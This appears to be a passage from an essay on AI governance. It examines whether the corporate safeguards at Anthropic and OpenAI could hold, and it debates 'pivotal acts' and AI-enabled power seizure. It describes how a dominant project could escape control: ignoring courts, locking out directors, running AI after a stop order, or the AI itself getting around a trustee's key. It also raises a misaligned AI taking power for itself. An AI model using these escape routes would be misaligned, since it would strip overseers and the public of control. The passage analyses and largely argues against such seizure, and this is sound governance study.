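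Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders can overrule the company's trust if the employees agree. Requiring the employees' consent is a real check while the company has thousands of employees, but it would be a much weaker check if AI did most of the work and only a few dozen people remained to vote.

OpenAI's commercial company is also a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26 percent of it after the restructuring and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power to block a release is clearer than anything in Anthropic's arrangements. Inside the company, however, Stokel-Walker notes that an advisory group only assesses risks and recommends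 safeguards, while Altman or someone designated in his place makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

The people who would have to overrule him are not very independent of the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment, reports that only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the commercial company's board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Christiano, who joined in September. The committee's power to halt releases would also do little to stop leaders from seizing control with an unreleased model, unless the committee used its wider authority over safety procedures to restrict internal use.

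All of these promises would be much harder to enforce once a project had gained a decisive strategic advantage:

| Promise | Who could enforce it now | How a project that had won could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Common good principle | Employees and the public, by protesting or leaving | Decide for itself what benefits humanity |
| Windfall clause | The other party to the contract, in court | Refuse to pay, or take what it wants without making a profit |
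| Anthropic's public benefit duty and trust | Large enough shareholders, in court, and the trustees, by replacing directors | Ignore the court, or lock the new directors out of the AI |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | The safety committee, the foundation and the attorney general | Keep running the AI after an order to stop |

A court order has force because officials, banks and police carry it out. A project that could overpower the state would have no reason to fear them. Anthropic's trust would be stronger if the trustees held a key needed to run or retrain the company's most capable model, because they could then stop it without the executives' cooperation. But the leaders, or the AI itself, might find a way around the key, so the trustees would have to act before the system became capable enough to make that possible.

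Written promises can help in the meantime. They give employees a clear point at which to refuse an order or call a regulator, and they make it harder for a leader to present each step towards domination as normal business.

### The case for taking the advantage

Some people think a well-intentioned project should take a decisive strategic advantage if it can. If superintelligence is coming anyway, a careful project that renounces domination may let a reckless company or a brutal government dominate instead. A good singleton could also end arms races, as Bostrom hoped.

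The project might not need to rule anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, uses the term "pivotal act" for a single action that greatly improves humanity's chances. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he gives the example of an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He uses the example to show how much power such an act would require, and does not propose it as a plan. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning in their example of the United States and China implies that a project should act if it sees a 30 percent chance that a rival will cause a catastrophe and only a 10 percent chance that its own attempt to prevent this will cause one.

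But the figures come from the project itself, and its leaders have strong motives to think well of their own judgement. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said in an Associated Press story that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". More projects also mean more chances for a mistake. If five projects could act, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one did. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, and recommended that anyone in such a position give weight to others' decisions not to act.

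Planning a pivotal act can do harm even if nobody carries it out. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that a company that intends to shut down everyone else's computers by force gives others good reason to distrust it and race against it. He preferred that developers help the rest of the world see the danger and regulate it.

A leader who seizes power with an AI also has to trust that AI completely. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that this would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because the leader could not easily use other people to control it. The project might also have just excluded the people best placed to notice that something was wrong. If it put the risk of its own plan at 10 percent, it should check whether that figure includes the danger of the AI taking power.

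The project's leaders might promise to give up power once the danger had passed, but nobody could force them to keep that promise. The danger might also last a long time, because companies could rebuild the chip factories within several years. The project would therefore have to keep watching the world or repeat the attack, and what began as a brief emergency measure could turn it into a permanent singleton.

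The argument for acting is strongest when a reckless rival is weeks from finishing a superintelligence and no government seems able to stop it. The project could then ask several governments to authorise a narrow action, such as disabling one data centre, and to share control of the AI that carries it out. That might stop the rival without leaving anyone dominant. But governments rarely reach agreement in a few weeks, so they would need to settle the procedure well in advance.
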